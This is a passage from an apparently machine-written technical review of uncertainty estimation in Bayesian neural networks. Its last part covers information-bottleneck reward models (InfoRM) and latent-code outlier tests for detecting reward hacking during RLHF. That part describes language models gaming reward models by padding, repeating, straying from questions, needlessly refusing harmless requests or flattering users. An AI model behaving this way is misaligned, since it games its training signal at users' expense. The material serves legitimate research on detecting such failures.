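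The best temperature was below 1 for the training inputs and for familiar test inputs under every measure of distance used. It was always higher for unfamiliar inputs, and often above 1. The exact value depended on the data and the measure, so these results do not provide a standard correction for unfamiliar inputs.

Odgers and colleagues also used IVON, a recent optimiser for mean-field posteriors, to train two neural networks on points from a sine wave. One had 16 units per layer and the other had 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger network's intervals were substantially wider in the region where the data lay. They describe this as preliminary evidence. There was no exact posterior for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show which network's intervals were closer to correct.

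### Cold posteriors in image classifiers

Researchers have often found that Bayesian neural networks predict better with a cold posterior (temperature T below 1), which is surprising because exact inference in a correct model should work best at T = 1. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) tested temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared seven approximate methods, two of them mean-field, on accuracy, likelihood, calibration error and a related score.

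Both mean-field methods improved markedly when cooled, but even at their best temperatures they were the weakest of the seven methods. Methods that train several networks and push them apart depended much less on temperature, and often matched or beat ordinary training. Changing the prior among four simple families made little difference. These results would be expected if cooling corrects an error of the mean-field approximation, though other researchers attribute part of the benefit of cooling to altered copies of training images, or to an incorrect likelihood or prior. Cheng and colleagues did not use altered copies, to rule out their influence.

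All the test images came from the same sets as the training images, so the experiments do not show how cooling affects confidence on unfamiliar ones, and there is a theoretical reason for concern. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) recounts a proof by Foong and colleagues that a mean-field network with one hidden layer of ReLU units cannot have high predictive variance between two regions where its variance is low. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. If the training data form two clusters, a temperature that makes such a network confident in both can also force it to be confident in the gap between them. Sufficiently wide networks with two hidden layers can in principle avoid this, but training by the ELBO is not guaranteed to find a distribution that does.

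Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, train mean-field classifiers for chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin lesions, and adjust their predictions with two temperatures. The temperature for an image depends on the classifier's confidence and uncertainty, and it rescales the network's output, not the distribution over its weights. If a familiar and an unfamiliar image receive the same confidence and uncertainty, this correction cannot separate them.

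### Very wide networks

In very wide networks, an information reward can help because the standard objective may produce predictions that hardly depend on the data. Coker and colleagues proved that this happens in regression networks of any depth with an odd activation function, such as tanh, where reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. As the number M of units per layer grows, the distribution of predictions under the best mean-field posterior approaches the distribution under the prior.

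The cause is the KL term. The best posterior must score at least as well as the prior on the ELBO, so its KL divergence from the prior cannot exceed the possible gain in fit, which has a limit that does not depend on M. With one hidden layer, the network's average prediction at an input x with d features is at most

⅔ √((1 + ‖x‖²/d)/M) × KL

in size. For an input with ‖x‖² = d and a divergence of 10 nats, the limit is 0.94 with 100 units and 0.094 with 10,000. The same departure from the prior therefore has less and less effect on predictions as the network widens.

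In an experiment with two training outcomes, −1 and 1, tanh networks with more than 1,000 units predicted values within about 0.01 of the prior mean of zero. On real data, including measurements of concrete, the error of the average prediction also grew as the networks got wider. A system that uses such a network and can abstain would have to escalate nearly every case or accept predictions that reflect little of the training data.

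The theorem does not extend to ReLU, which is not an odd function. The average output of a ReLU unit under the prior is positive and varies with the input. Shifting the mean of every output weight by 1/√M therefore makes the average prediction depend on the input, while adding only half a nat to the total KL divergence from the prior, regardless of width. Coker and colleagues used this to construct a data set on which the ReLU network's predictions do not converge to the prior. In their other experiments, wider ReLU networks still fitted the data less well, but did not always approach the prior. The calculated limits are also too loose to predict failure at commonly used widths.

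Lowering the KL weight can restore the influence of the data. *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (Huix, Durmus and colleagues, 2022) found that in very wide two-layer networks, the two ELBO terms balance only if one rescales the KL term according to the ratio of observations to neurons. How quickly the weight should fall depends on how the network scales its output, and the mean and variance can require different rates.

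Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, whose output scales in the same way as in the networks of Coker and colleagues. They compared the limiting predictions with those of the exact posterior at infinite width:

| How the KL weight falls as M grows | Average prediction | Predictive variance |
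|---|---|---|
| More slowly than 1/√M | Same as the prior | Same as the prior |
| As 1/√M, with the right constant | Exact | Same as the prior |
| Between 1/√M and 1/M | Least squares | Same as the prior |
| As 1/M, with the right constant | Least squares | Exact |
| Faster than 1/M | Least squares | Zero |

None of these schedules restores both the average prediction and the variance. The average prediction depends on a single neuron, which becomes useful once the KL weight is of order 1/√M. The variance depends on all M neurons, each contributing only a small share, so the data do not reduce the variance until the KL weight is of order 1/M.

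In a simulation with 40 data points, the exact posterior had an average prediction of 1.026 and a variance of 0.25 at the test input. The schedule that restored the average left the variance near 0.5, the prior value, while the one that restored the variance moved the average to about 2.05, the least-squares prediction. The reward therefore corrects part of the failure, but a setting that gives the intervals the right width can centre them on the wrong value. Zhang and Randrianarisoa also assumed that training inputs vary equally in every direction, so their results do not cover the neglected directions in which Odgers and colleagues found overconfidence.

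### Penalising dependence among the weights

A different information term addresses the missing correlations directly. Wu and Blei (2026), in *Extending Mean-Field Variational Inference via Entropic Regularization*, allow any distribution q over the latent variables and maximise

ELBO − λ KL(q(w) ‖ q₁(w₁) q₂(w₂) … )

where q₁, q₂ and so on are the distributions of the individual variables under q. The added KL divergence is zero when the variables are independent. It is a form of mutual information, but it measures how much the latent variables reveal about one another, whereas InfoVAE's reward concerns how much they reveal about the data. Setting λ to zero gives exact inference, and a very large λ gives the mean-field approximation.

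Reducing this penalty brings both variances in the two-weight example closer to their exact values. With λ = 1, the best Gaussian approximation has a variance of 0.14 for the familiar input and 0.46 for the unfamiliar one. The exact values are 0.091 and 1, and the mean-field approximation gives 0.167 for both. Changing the KL weight could not improve both variances, because it moves them in the same direction.

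The difficulty is the amount of computation. Wu and Blei start from the separate distributions of the variables, then calculate how to link them. With N samples of each of D variables, one step of the basic calculation averages over Nᴰ⁻¹ combinations, so 10 samples of each of 20 weights would require 10¹⁹ terms. Using random subsets of the combinations reduces the work, and models with special structure allow faster calculation. Wu and Blei tested the method on Gaussian distributions, a linear regression and a hierarchical model of results from eight schools, all of which have far fewer latent variables than a modern neural network.

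## Exact weight posteriors, and methods that train on unfamiliar inputs

An exact posterior over a network's weights should remove any overconfidence that the mean-field approximation causes. It does in the two-weight example of the previous section, where the system escalated the unfamiliar input with the exact posterior but not with the mean-field one. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a deep network, but in 2021 researchers at New York University and Google approximated it closely using an enormous amount of computation. Their network was more accurate than an ordinary one on familiar images but less accurate on damaged ones. Where the training data contain no information about a weight, its exact posterior is the same as its prior, and designers rarely choose that prior with unfamiliar inputs in mind.

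### Near-exact sampling for an image classifier

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a particle sliding over a landscape shaped by the posterior density, and records the particle's position at intervals. Given enough time, the recorded positions are samples from the exact posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, 2021) ran this method on 512 specialised processors for a 20-layer network and 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. They kept 240 samples from each of three independent chains. Every sample took 70,248 steps, each using the whole training set, and the full run took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. They present the method as a research tool, not a practical one.

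The samples are closer to exact for predictions than for weights. About 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard check of agreement between chains, but some individual weights clearly failed it.

On familiar test images, the sampled posterior had better accuracy and log-likelihood than ordinary training, a mean-field approximation and an ensemble of 50 networks. It did so at a temperature of 1, without the cooling that mean-field methods need. Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the cold posterior effect to training on altered copies of images, which they did not do.

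Detection of unfamiliar images improved much less. The AUROCs for a network trained on CIFAR-10 were:

| Method | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-exact posterior | 0.881 | 0.857 |
| Ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN, a specialised detector | 0.967 | 0.858 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.991 | 0.882 |

The score for the near-exact posterior was the confidence of the averaged prediction. Predictive disagreement might have done better or worse. On this evidence, removing nearly all the approximation error improves on an ensemble by at most 0.03.

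Surprisingly, the near-exact posterior was the least robust of the five methods compared, including mean-field, on CIFAR-10 test images under 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. At high severity, even a single ordinary network did better. The near-exact posterior classified 44% of the most heavily pixelated images correctly and the ordinary network 69%, although the near-exact posterior was more than five points ahead on clean images.

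An abstaining system could tolerate lower accuracy if its uncertainty rose enough for it to escalate the extra mistakes. The comparison gives little reason to expect this, because it included both accuracy and log-likelihood, which penalises confident errors. However, log-likelihood does not measure how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

### Weights that training never constrains

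The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, with a value of zero. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is multiplied by zero in every training example, so it has no effect on the likelihood and its posterior equals its prior. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, trace the poor robustness to weights like these. They take random values in each network sampled from the exact posterior. Ordinary training, which optimises for the single most probable set of weights, moves them to zero because only its penalty on large weights affects them. If fog or noise then brightens the corners of a test image, the change has no effect through these weights in the ordinary network, but the sampled networks pass it on through their random weights.

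For example, suppose a unit outputs x₁ + wx₂ when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, that x₂ was zero throughout training, and that w has a standard Gaussian prior. Ordinary training has set w to zero, so when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 5, the unit outputs 1. Under the exact posterior, the sum has mean 1 and standard deviation 5, and the output has mean 2.53 and standard deviation 3.25. If x₂ is only noise, the right answer is 1 and the Bayesian average is badly wrong. However, the output's standard deviation is far above 0.5, the escalation threshold used in the previous section, which makes it a useful warning that the answer may be wrong.

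In a linear model the average would still be 1, because positive and negative values of w would cancel. The harm occurs only in models that are non-linear in their weights.

Izmailov and colleagues proved that if some weighted sum of the input features is constant across the training set, the corresponding combination of first-layer weights keeps its prior distribution. Pixels that are black in every training image are a special case. In convolutional networks, the same result holds for small patches of the image. They checked this on MNIST by comparing the directions in which the training images vary most and least. Along the directions of least variation, the sampled weights matched the prior almost exactly. Adding noise along the 50 directions of least variation hurt the Bayesian network's performance but barely affected the ordinary network. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation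 affected both about equally.

The theory also predicts that noise will reduce accuracy more than rotation or rescaling, because noise breaks the linear relations among pixels and the other two mostly preserve them. Bayesian neural networks did worst on noise, as predicted. The largest failures on MNIST came with fog and changed brightness, where a convolutional network with a heavy-tailed prior did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

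Mean-field networks seem to avoid much of this. The two-weight example suggests this is partly because their weight distribution is too narrow in directions that training does not constrain. This narrowness keeps a disagreement score from detecting an unfamiliar input, but it also keeps random weights from distorting the prediction. Cooling the near-exact posterior, which narrows it in every direction, also improved accuracy on noisy images.

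Izmailov and colleagues propose a remedy that works in a similar way. Their prior gives first-layer weights a small variance along directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. This prior improved accuracy under most corruptions and made the Bayesian network competitive with ensembles, though ordinary training remained better on images with altered contrast. In the one-unit example, cutting the prior variance of w to 0.01 brings the average output back to 1.00 and reduces the standard deviation from 3.25 to 0.49. Because 0.49 is just under the threshold, the system now answers instead of escalating. Answering is right if x₂ is noise, but x₂ could also be the first sign of a disease absent from the training data, in which case the system should have escalated.

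### The prior over functions

A prior over weights, combined with an architecture, implies a prior over the functions the network could represent. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, argue that this implied prior determines whether exact inference can detect unfamiliar inputs. They begin with a model that contains only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data have ruled out one of them, no uncertainty remains, even at inputs far from the data. Detection therefore requires a prior under which many functions agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere.

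Gaussian processes make this concrete, because they define a prior over functions directly and allow exact inference. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. With one training input at 0, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the posterior variance at x is

1 − k(x, 0)²/1.1

The most common kernel falls off smoothly with distance, here as exp(−x²/2). The variance is then 0.09 at the training input, 0.67 at x = 1 and 1.00 at x = 3, so it works as a familiarity score. With more data, the variance behaves roughly like a constant minus an estimate of the density of the training inputs.

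Very wide Bayesian networks are equivalent to Gaussian processes whose kernels depend on the activation function. For ReLU networks, the prior variance varies across inputs and the kernel does not track distance, so the posterior variance does not reliably show how far an input is from the training data. Henning and colleagues confirmed the problem on two-dimensional data, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of moderate width gave a similar pattern. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021), a longer paper by two of them, adds an example with images. After exact inference on pairs of MNIST digits, an infinitely wide ReLU model was much more uncertain about one of its own test digits than about one image of clothing.

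Networks with cosine activations, or with units that respond only near a learned centre, behave better because they imply kernels close to the smooth one above. The weight prior also matters. In one regression example, two priors for the same network both fitted the data well but gave very different uncertainties away from the data.

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good generalisation and good detection can conflict. A designer who knows that a function repeats with period 3 can use a periodic kernel, but the variance at x = 3 is then 0.09, the same as at the training input. In D'Angelo and Henning's own periodic example, the periodic prior had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the smooth one, but its uncertainty did not indicate where the data lay. Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. If the function really is periodic, the system can answer correctly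 at x = 3 and does not need to escalate, but if it is not, the variance would not reveal the wrong assumption.

These 2021 results do not rule out an advantage for Bayesian detection in particular settings. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) compared five Bayesian scores with four non-Bayesian ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using at most 5,000 training images. The Bayesian scores did better than their non-Bayesian counterparts. With so little data, many different functions fit, and disagreement between functions can be informative when that happens.

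### Posteriors with separate widths on and off the data

Other recent work tries to recover the correlations that mean-field approximations lose, without the cost of sampling. *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) divides the space of weights into two parts. For each training example, it takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the D weights. A direction belongs to the kernel, or null space, if moving along it leaves every one of these losses unchanged to first order. All directions at right angles to the kernel form the image. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian around the trained weights with just two adjustable widths:

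covariance = σ²_ker × (projection onto the kernel) + σ²_im × (projection onto the image)

This posterior has fewer adjustable widths than a mean-field one, but it correlates all the weights. An earlier method by Miani, Roy and Hauberg, which Fadel and colleagues use for comparison, fixes the trained weights and allows variance only in the kernel. Using that null-space posterior amounts to assuming that the training data are noise-free.

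The two-weight example shows what this division achieves. The training inputs constrain only the sum of the weights, so the difference is the kernel direction. With the prior variance held at 1, the predictive variances are:

| Posterior | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.091 | 1 |
| Mean-field, KL weight 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Two widths, KL weight 1 | 0.091 | 1 |
| Two widths, KL weight 0.5 | 0.048 | 1 |
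| Null-space | 0 | 1 |

Lowering the KL weight, which acts as an information reward, no longer affects the unfamiliar input. This matters in practice, because Fadel and colleagues used KL weights of 0.0001 or less to stop the KL term from dominating training. They also tie the prior variance to σ²_ker and train both together. In a linear model with R kernel directions, the best value is then

σ²_ker = σ²_im + ‖trained weights‖²/(D − R)

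The KL weight affects this formula only through σ²_im. The formula contains no information about unfamiliar inputs, so the width away from the data mainly reflects the size of the trained weights. In a deep network, only small movements within the kernel preserve the losses, and the fit to the data also limits the width.

Computing the projection exactly would require handling all the training gradients at once. VIKING instead updates its random samples batch by batch, adding new noise each time so that the samples follow the kernel as the weights change. This adds ten solver iterations to each training step, and each iteration requires gradient computations.

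Fadel and colleagues scored images by how much the predicted probabilities varied across 20 sampled networks. The table gives AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar images, and the mean-field method is IVON. KMNIST contains Japanese characters, and EMNIST extends MNIST to letters.

| Training images → unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | IVON | Null-space | VIKING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits → clothing | 0.928 | 0.948 | 0.899 | 0.972 |
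| Digits → KMNIST | 0.934 | 0.945 | 0.856 | 0.965 |
| Digits → EMNIST | 0.890 | 0.918 | 0.893 | 0.913 |
| Clothing → digits | 0.728 | 0.801 | 0.914 | 0.898 |
| Clothing → KMNIST | 0.791 | 0.867 | 0.907 | 0.926 |
| Clothing → EMNIST | 0.659 | 0.739 | 0.928 | 0.830 |

VIKING beat the mean-field method in five of the six rows, by around 0.1 for digits and 0.09 for EMNIST when the training images were clothing. The null-space posterior beat VIKING in two rows but did worse than ordinary training in two others. Its figures come from the earlier study's networks, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

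Calibration is harder to assess. These are the results on familiar CIFAR-10 test images:

| Method | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.824 | 0.869 | 0.075 |
| IVON | 0.835 | 0.763 | 0.086 |
| Null-space | 0.855 | 0.701 | 0.559 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.919 | 0.891 | 0.064 |
| VIKING | 0.877 | 0.893 | 0.041 |

The usual expected calibration error cannot exceed the error rate plus one minus the mean confidence, which is 0.444 for the null-space posterior, so the reported 0.559 must measure something else. On MNIST, VIKING's reported 0.096 also exceeds its limit of 0.017. Comparing mean confidence with accuracy is safer, and it shows that VIKING was overconfident by 1.6 percentage points and ordinary training by 4.5, while IVON was underconfident by 7.2 points and the null-space posterior by 15.4. On a network of 21.7 million weights,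 VIKING was more accurate than IVON (88.7% against 87.6%) but had a slightly higher reported calibration error.

These calibration results cover only familiar images, and the problem with corrupted images could return. A weight attached to a pixel that is black in every training image has zero gradient on all of them, so it lies in the kernel and receives the full width σ²_ker. The kernel includes directions that change predictions away from the training data, but also directions that change no predictions, such as doubling the weight into a ReLU unit while halving the weight out of it. Spread along the second kind, however large, produces no disagreement at any input.

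### Specifying uncertainty away from the data

Exact inference returns the prior wherever data are absent, so a designer who wants high uncertainty there has to specify it explicitly. Four kinds of method do this, and all of them need example inputs from those regions.

A function-space prior specifies the distribution of the network's outputs directly, for instance by requiring them to behave like a Gaussian process with the smooth kernel. The methods that D'Angelo and Henning discuss enforce this only on a chosen set of inputs. One of them, the ridgelet prior, constructs a weight prior that reproduces a given Gaussian process within a chosen region, but the network's functions can look quite different outside it. D'Angelo and Henning consider choosing the set of inputs conceptually related to training on unfamiliar data.

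Noise-contrastive priors generate the unfamiliar inputs automatically by adding noise to training inputs. They penalise the network unless its predictions for these noisy copies are close to a wide target distribution. Ran and colleagues similarly used noisy images for an autoencoder's codes. Both methods rely on the hope that high uncertainty just outside the data will extend further out.

A third approach rewards predictive disagreement at chosen unfamiliar inputs x̃, by adding

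λ I(y;w|x̃)

to the training objective. This is a mutual-information reward, but it has nearly the opposite effect to the rewards in earlier sections. Those narrow the distributions of codes or weights, whereas rewarding I(y;w|x̃) widens the weight distribution in the directions that affect predictions at x̃.

In the two-weight regression, with noise of variance 1, the disagreement at x̃ is ½ log(1 + v), where v is the variance of the predicted mean. When x̃ is the unfamiliar input, with x₁ = −x₂, and λ is 1, an approximation that can represent correlations between the weights raises v from 1 to 1.62 and keeps the variance for the familiar input at 0.091. A mean-field approximation must widen for both inputs or neither, and its variance rises only from 0.167 to 0.179. The reward therefore works best when the approximation is flexible enough to represent these correlations. It also moves a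 correct posterior away from the exact answer, so the resulting variance is a deliberate warning signal rather than an estimate of the uncertainty that remains given the data.

The fourth approach, outlier training, trains the network to give low confidence to unlabelled images from other sources. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) combines this with a Bayesian neural network and a penalty on calibration error, using CIFAR-100 for familiar images and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, for unfamiliar ones.

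Low confidence and disagreement between sampled networks require different scores. If outlier training makes every sampled network give all classes equal probability, the networks agree, so a system that escalates images when the networks disagree would miss the unfamiliar ones. Operators need to know which behaviour the training encouraged before they choose a score.

Outlier training can also disturb calibration on familiar inputs. Suppose a certain kind of image is equally common in the familiar and outlier sets, and that every familiar example of it belongs to one of ten classes. If the outlier loss asks for equal probabilities and has a weight of 0.5, the best possible confidence is

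(1 + 0.5 × 0.1)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.70

although the answer would be right for every familiar example. Huang treats detection and familiar calibration as conflicting objectives and handles the conflict by abstaining. A further selection step withholds answers where it expects confidence and accuracy to differ. That can restore calibration among the answered cases, but the operator pays for it with more escalations of familiar ones.

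### Which unfamiliar inputs to choose

All four methods share a weakness, which a calculation can put in numbers. Take a linear model with 1,000 features whose approximate posterior gives every input of length 1 a predictive variance of 0.167. Suppose a disagreement reward raises this to 1 along one chosen direction and changes nothing else. At an angle θ from that direction, the variance is

0.167 + 0.833 cos²θ

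A system that escalates when the standard deviation exceeds 0.5 (a variance above 0.25) escalates inputs within about 72 degrees of the chosen direction. In two or three dimensions, that would cover most inputs. In 1,000 dimensions, however, cos²θ averages only 0.001 for a random direction, which gives a variance of 0.168, so the system accepts nearly all such inputs. Raising the average variance to the threshold would require rewards along 100 directions at right angles to one another.

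Training on one kind of unfamiliar input may help with others, because real unfamiliar inputs are not random directions and a deep network shares features among inputs. How much it helps depends on which inputs are used for training. If the chest X-ray classifier is trained on photographs of animals, it might learn to flag photographs in general but get no better at flagging X-rays that show an unfamiliar disease. Noisy copies of X-rays are closer to the training data, but the network may learn to detect the noise. This weakness can go unnoticed on a benchmark if the unfamiliar test images resemble the outliers used in training.

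D'Angelo and Henning suggest searching the input space for points where the network is confident and checking whether they look like training data. This avoids having to choose unfamiliar inputs to test on. Any of these points that look like nothing in the training set reveal a failure that chosen test sets might miss. In their experiments on pairs of digits, the points where the network was least uncertain were often not recognisable as familiar images.

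## Information-bottleneck reward models for language-model training

A reward model is a network that predicts how much people would like an answer. Training a language model to raise this predicted score tends to find any unfamiliar answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. InfoRM, a reward model with an information bottleneck, reduces such errors in some settings, and its latent code can help reveal when they occur.

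### Reward models and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has three stages. Engineers first fine-tune a language model on example answers, which produces the initial model. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns a number r for each answer such that

probability that people prefer a to b = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A lead of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a lead of 3 to 95%. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the reward of its own answers.

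Reward hacking occurs when the language model finds answers that score well but are bad. For example, people often prefer detailed answers, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and the language model then pads its answers. It may also repeat itself, stray from the question or refuse harmless requests. Typically, quality rises with the reward at first, then falls while the reward keeps rising. By then the answers differ from those in the comparisons used to train the reward model, so they are unfamiliar inputs to it. If the reward model is overconfident and scores these bad answers highly, the language model learns to produce more of them.

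The usual defence against reward hacking is a KL penalty that keeps the language model's word probabilities close to those of the initial model. This limits hacking, but it also limits improvement. With a score that warns of hacking, engineers could also stop training when hacking begins or pass suspicious answers to a person.

### A bottleneck for preference pairs

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, start from the objective

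I(s;y) − β I(x;s|y)

where x is a pair of answers, s their codes and y the label that records which one people preferred. This has the same form as Fischer's conditional bottleneck, but the training differs. Since I(x;s|y) cannot exceed I(x;s), Miao and colleagues penalise an upper bound on I(x;s), as in the ordinary bottleneck. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, training maximises

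log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − β [KL(e(s|a) ‖ N(0, I)) + KL(e(s|b) ‖ N(0, I))]

A language model takes the prompt and one answer as input, and an extra layer outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each dimension of the code, which usually has 128 dimensions. A small network then converts a code drawn from this distribution into the reward. The marginal is a fixed standard Gaussian, whereas the bottleneck classifiers described earlier used a learned marginal.

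A preference label carries at most log 2 = 0.69 nats, so the penalty could in principle remove nearly all other information about the answers. The best results came with β = 0.1. If 25% of labels are wrong, the (1 − 2p)² limit from the classifier section is 0.25, so β = 0.1 is low enough to allow an informative code.

### Tests of the bottleneck alone

Miao and colleagues ran simulations to observe reward hacking directly, using a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on its labels, and then trained a language model of 1.4 billion parameters against these smaller models. With a standard reward model, the gold score fell late in training while the learned score kept rising, especially when 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising. InfoRM also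 remained fairly stable when the reinforcement learning used prompts from a different collection.

The next experiments used Vicuna, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, and real human preferences from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4 compared the resulting models' answers, with each pair presented in both orders. On helpfulness prompts, the model trained with InfoRM won 54.5% of comparisons against the one trained with a standard reward model, lost 12.0% and tied the rest. Against the one trained with WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, it won 41.1% and lost 25.5%. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, InfoRM and WARM were almost level, with InfoRM winning 30.3% and losing 29.2%.

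On familiar data, the reward model with the bottleneck picked the answer people preferred 73.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the standard model. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the bottleneck raised accuracy from 40.6% to 46.9%. This suggests that the bottleneck helps mainly with unfamiliar answers, which matter most during reinforcement learning.

### Outliers as a warning

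Miao and colleagues also compared the codes of answers from before and after reinforcement learning. Most answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked had codes far from those of the initial model's answers. Outliers in the features of a standard reward model were often normal answers. Compression may make unusual inputs stand out, as with classifiers. InfoRM can also monitor training that uses a different reward model.

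To measure this, they proposed the Cluster Separation Index. It groups the trained model's answers into clusters by their codes, multiplies the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest code from the initial model by the number of answers in the cluster, and sums the results. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers form a cluster at distance 0.2, and 50 hacked answers form one at distance 10. The index is 190 + 500 = 690. If half the answers were hacked instead, with the same distances, it would be 5,100.

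In one run with a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, as outliers appeared. An automatic rule stops training when the index changes by more than ten times its average earlier change. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the warning comes with some delay and requires generating answers to test prompts. Their pseudocode treats all isolated points as one cluster, so if outliers lie on opposite sides of the familiar codes, the cluster's centre could fall close to those codes. The index describes a batch of answers, so an operator cannot use it to decide which individual answers to escalate.

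### Mahalanobis distance and a statistical test

The follow-up by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, scores each answer separately. If the initial model's codes have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, an answer with code s gets the Mahalanobis distance

D(s) = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)]

If the initial codes are Gaussian with d dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. An answer counts as an outlier if a distance at least as large as its own would occur less than 1% of the time under this distribution. The share of answers that are outliers, called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, is used to measure how severe the hacking is.

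In a code of 128 dimensions, a typical familiar answer has a distance of about 11.3, and the threshold is about 13.0. Small deviations in many directions can trigger the test, but if an otherwise ordinary answer is shifted by five standard deviations in a single direction, the test flags it only about one time in five.

The 1% is also a nominal false-alarm rate, not a measured one. Before the test, Miao and colleagues apply a mapping that makes hacked answers easier to distinguish and keep only samples in a high-probability region so that the codes look more Gaussian. If the discarded samples include unusual but acceptable initial answers, similar answers would trigger more false alarms than 1% suggests.

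They tested the distance with four language models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) on 15 data sets, including questions, instructions and safety prompts. In the plots, hacked answers had much larger distances than normal ones. With Euclidean distance, which the earlier index used, the two groups overlapped heavily in a comparison on AlpacaFarm. With a standard reward model, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Stopping at that point gave better answers than training with a KL penalty. These results support using the distance as an alarm during training. But the evidence for detection is mainly plots, without the AUROCs or error rates an operator would need to set a threshold for individual answers.

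### Keeping training near familiar codes

The distance can also enter the training objective, so that the language model maximises

r − γD

averaged over its answers. This allows the wording to change freely as long as the codes stay close to familiar ones. A γ of 0.1 worked best.

Miao and colleagues justify the penalty by considering uncertainty in the reward model's weights. If the reward is a weighted sum of the code's dimensions, the preference data leave a range of plausible weights. The lowest reward those weights give is the estimated reward minus a multiple of a distance like D. The calculation resembles the exact predictive variance in the two-weight regression and includes the correlations that a mean-field approximation leaves out.

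However, the derivation assumes a linear reward and independent codes for the two answers in a pair, whereas InfoRM computes the reward with a small neural network and both answers respond to the same prompt. Any part of the code that reflects only the prompt cancels when the reward model compares the two answers, so the data provide little information about its weight. The initial model's codes can still vary widely along that part, in which case D indicates low uncertainty about it.

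The experiments compared InfoRM with a standard reward model (with and without a KL penalty), three kinds of ensemble, and WARM. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses, as judged by GPT-4, on the harmlessness prompts, where hacking was more common.

| Language model | InfoRM against standard | InfoRM against standard with KL penalty | InfoRM with distance penalty against standard with KL penalty |
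|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 63.6 / 7.6 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.6 / 9.5 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.7 / 5.9 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 33.9 / 27.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 69.2 / 6.5 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 18.8 |

InfoRM beat the KL penalty on all four models when combined with the distance penalty but lost on two of them without it, although Miao and colleagues write that InfoRM consistently outperforms the existing approaches. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM alone clearly beat the KL penalty, with 62–71% wins and 9–15% losses, and adding the distance penalty helped only a little.

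InfoRM with the distance penalty also had a very low share of outliers, but this is weak evidence that hacking stopped. Training directly reduced the distance that the outlier test uses, so a bad answer with a familiar code would lower the share as much as a good one. The win rates are better evidence because they don't depend on the codes.

### How far GPT-4's labels can be trusted

There was no true list of hacked answers, so GPT-4 labelled each answer by checking it for severe repetition, excessive caution or extensive departure from the question. GPT-4 had no access to the codes, so the agreement between its labels and the distances is evidence. Random labelling errors would blur the separation in the plots rather than create it.

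The labels cover a limited range of bad answers. A fluent, relevant answer that contains an invented fact or flatters the user meets none of the three criteria. If the reward model overrated such answers, the plots would show them as normal wherever their codes fell. The results are therefore evidence that the method can detect visibly degenerate answers, though simply counting repeated sentences or refusals might also catch some of these.

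*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), by some of the same researchers, checked the labels against those of two expert annotators. GPT-4's labels matched the annotators' on 97.5% of dialogue cases. For summaries, where hacking was hard to describe to GPT-4, labels based on InfoRM's codes matched on 95%. But agreement depends on how common hacking is, since a detector that never flagged anything would also reach 95% if only 5% of the cases were hacked.

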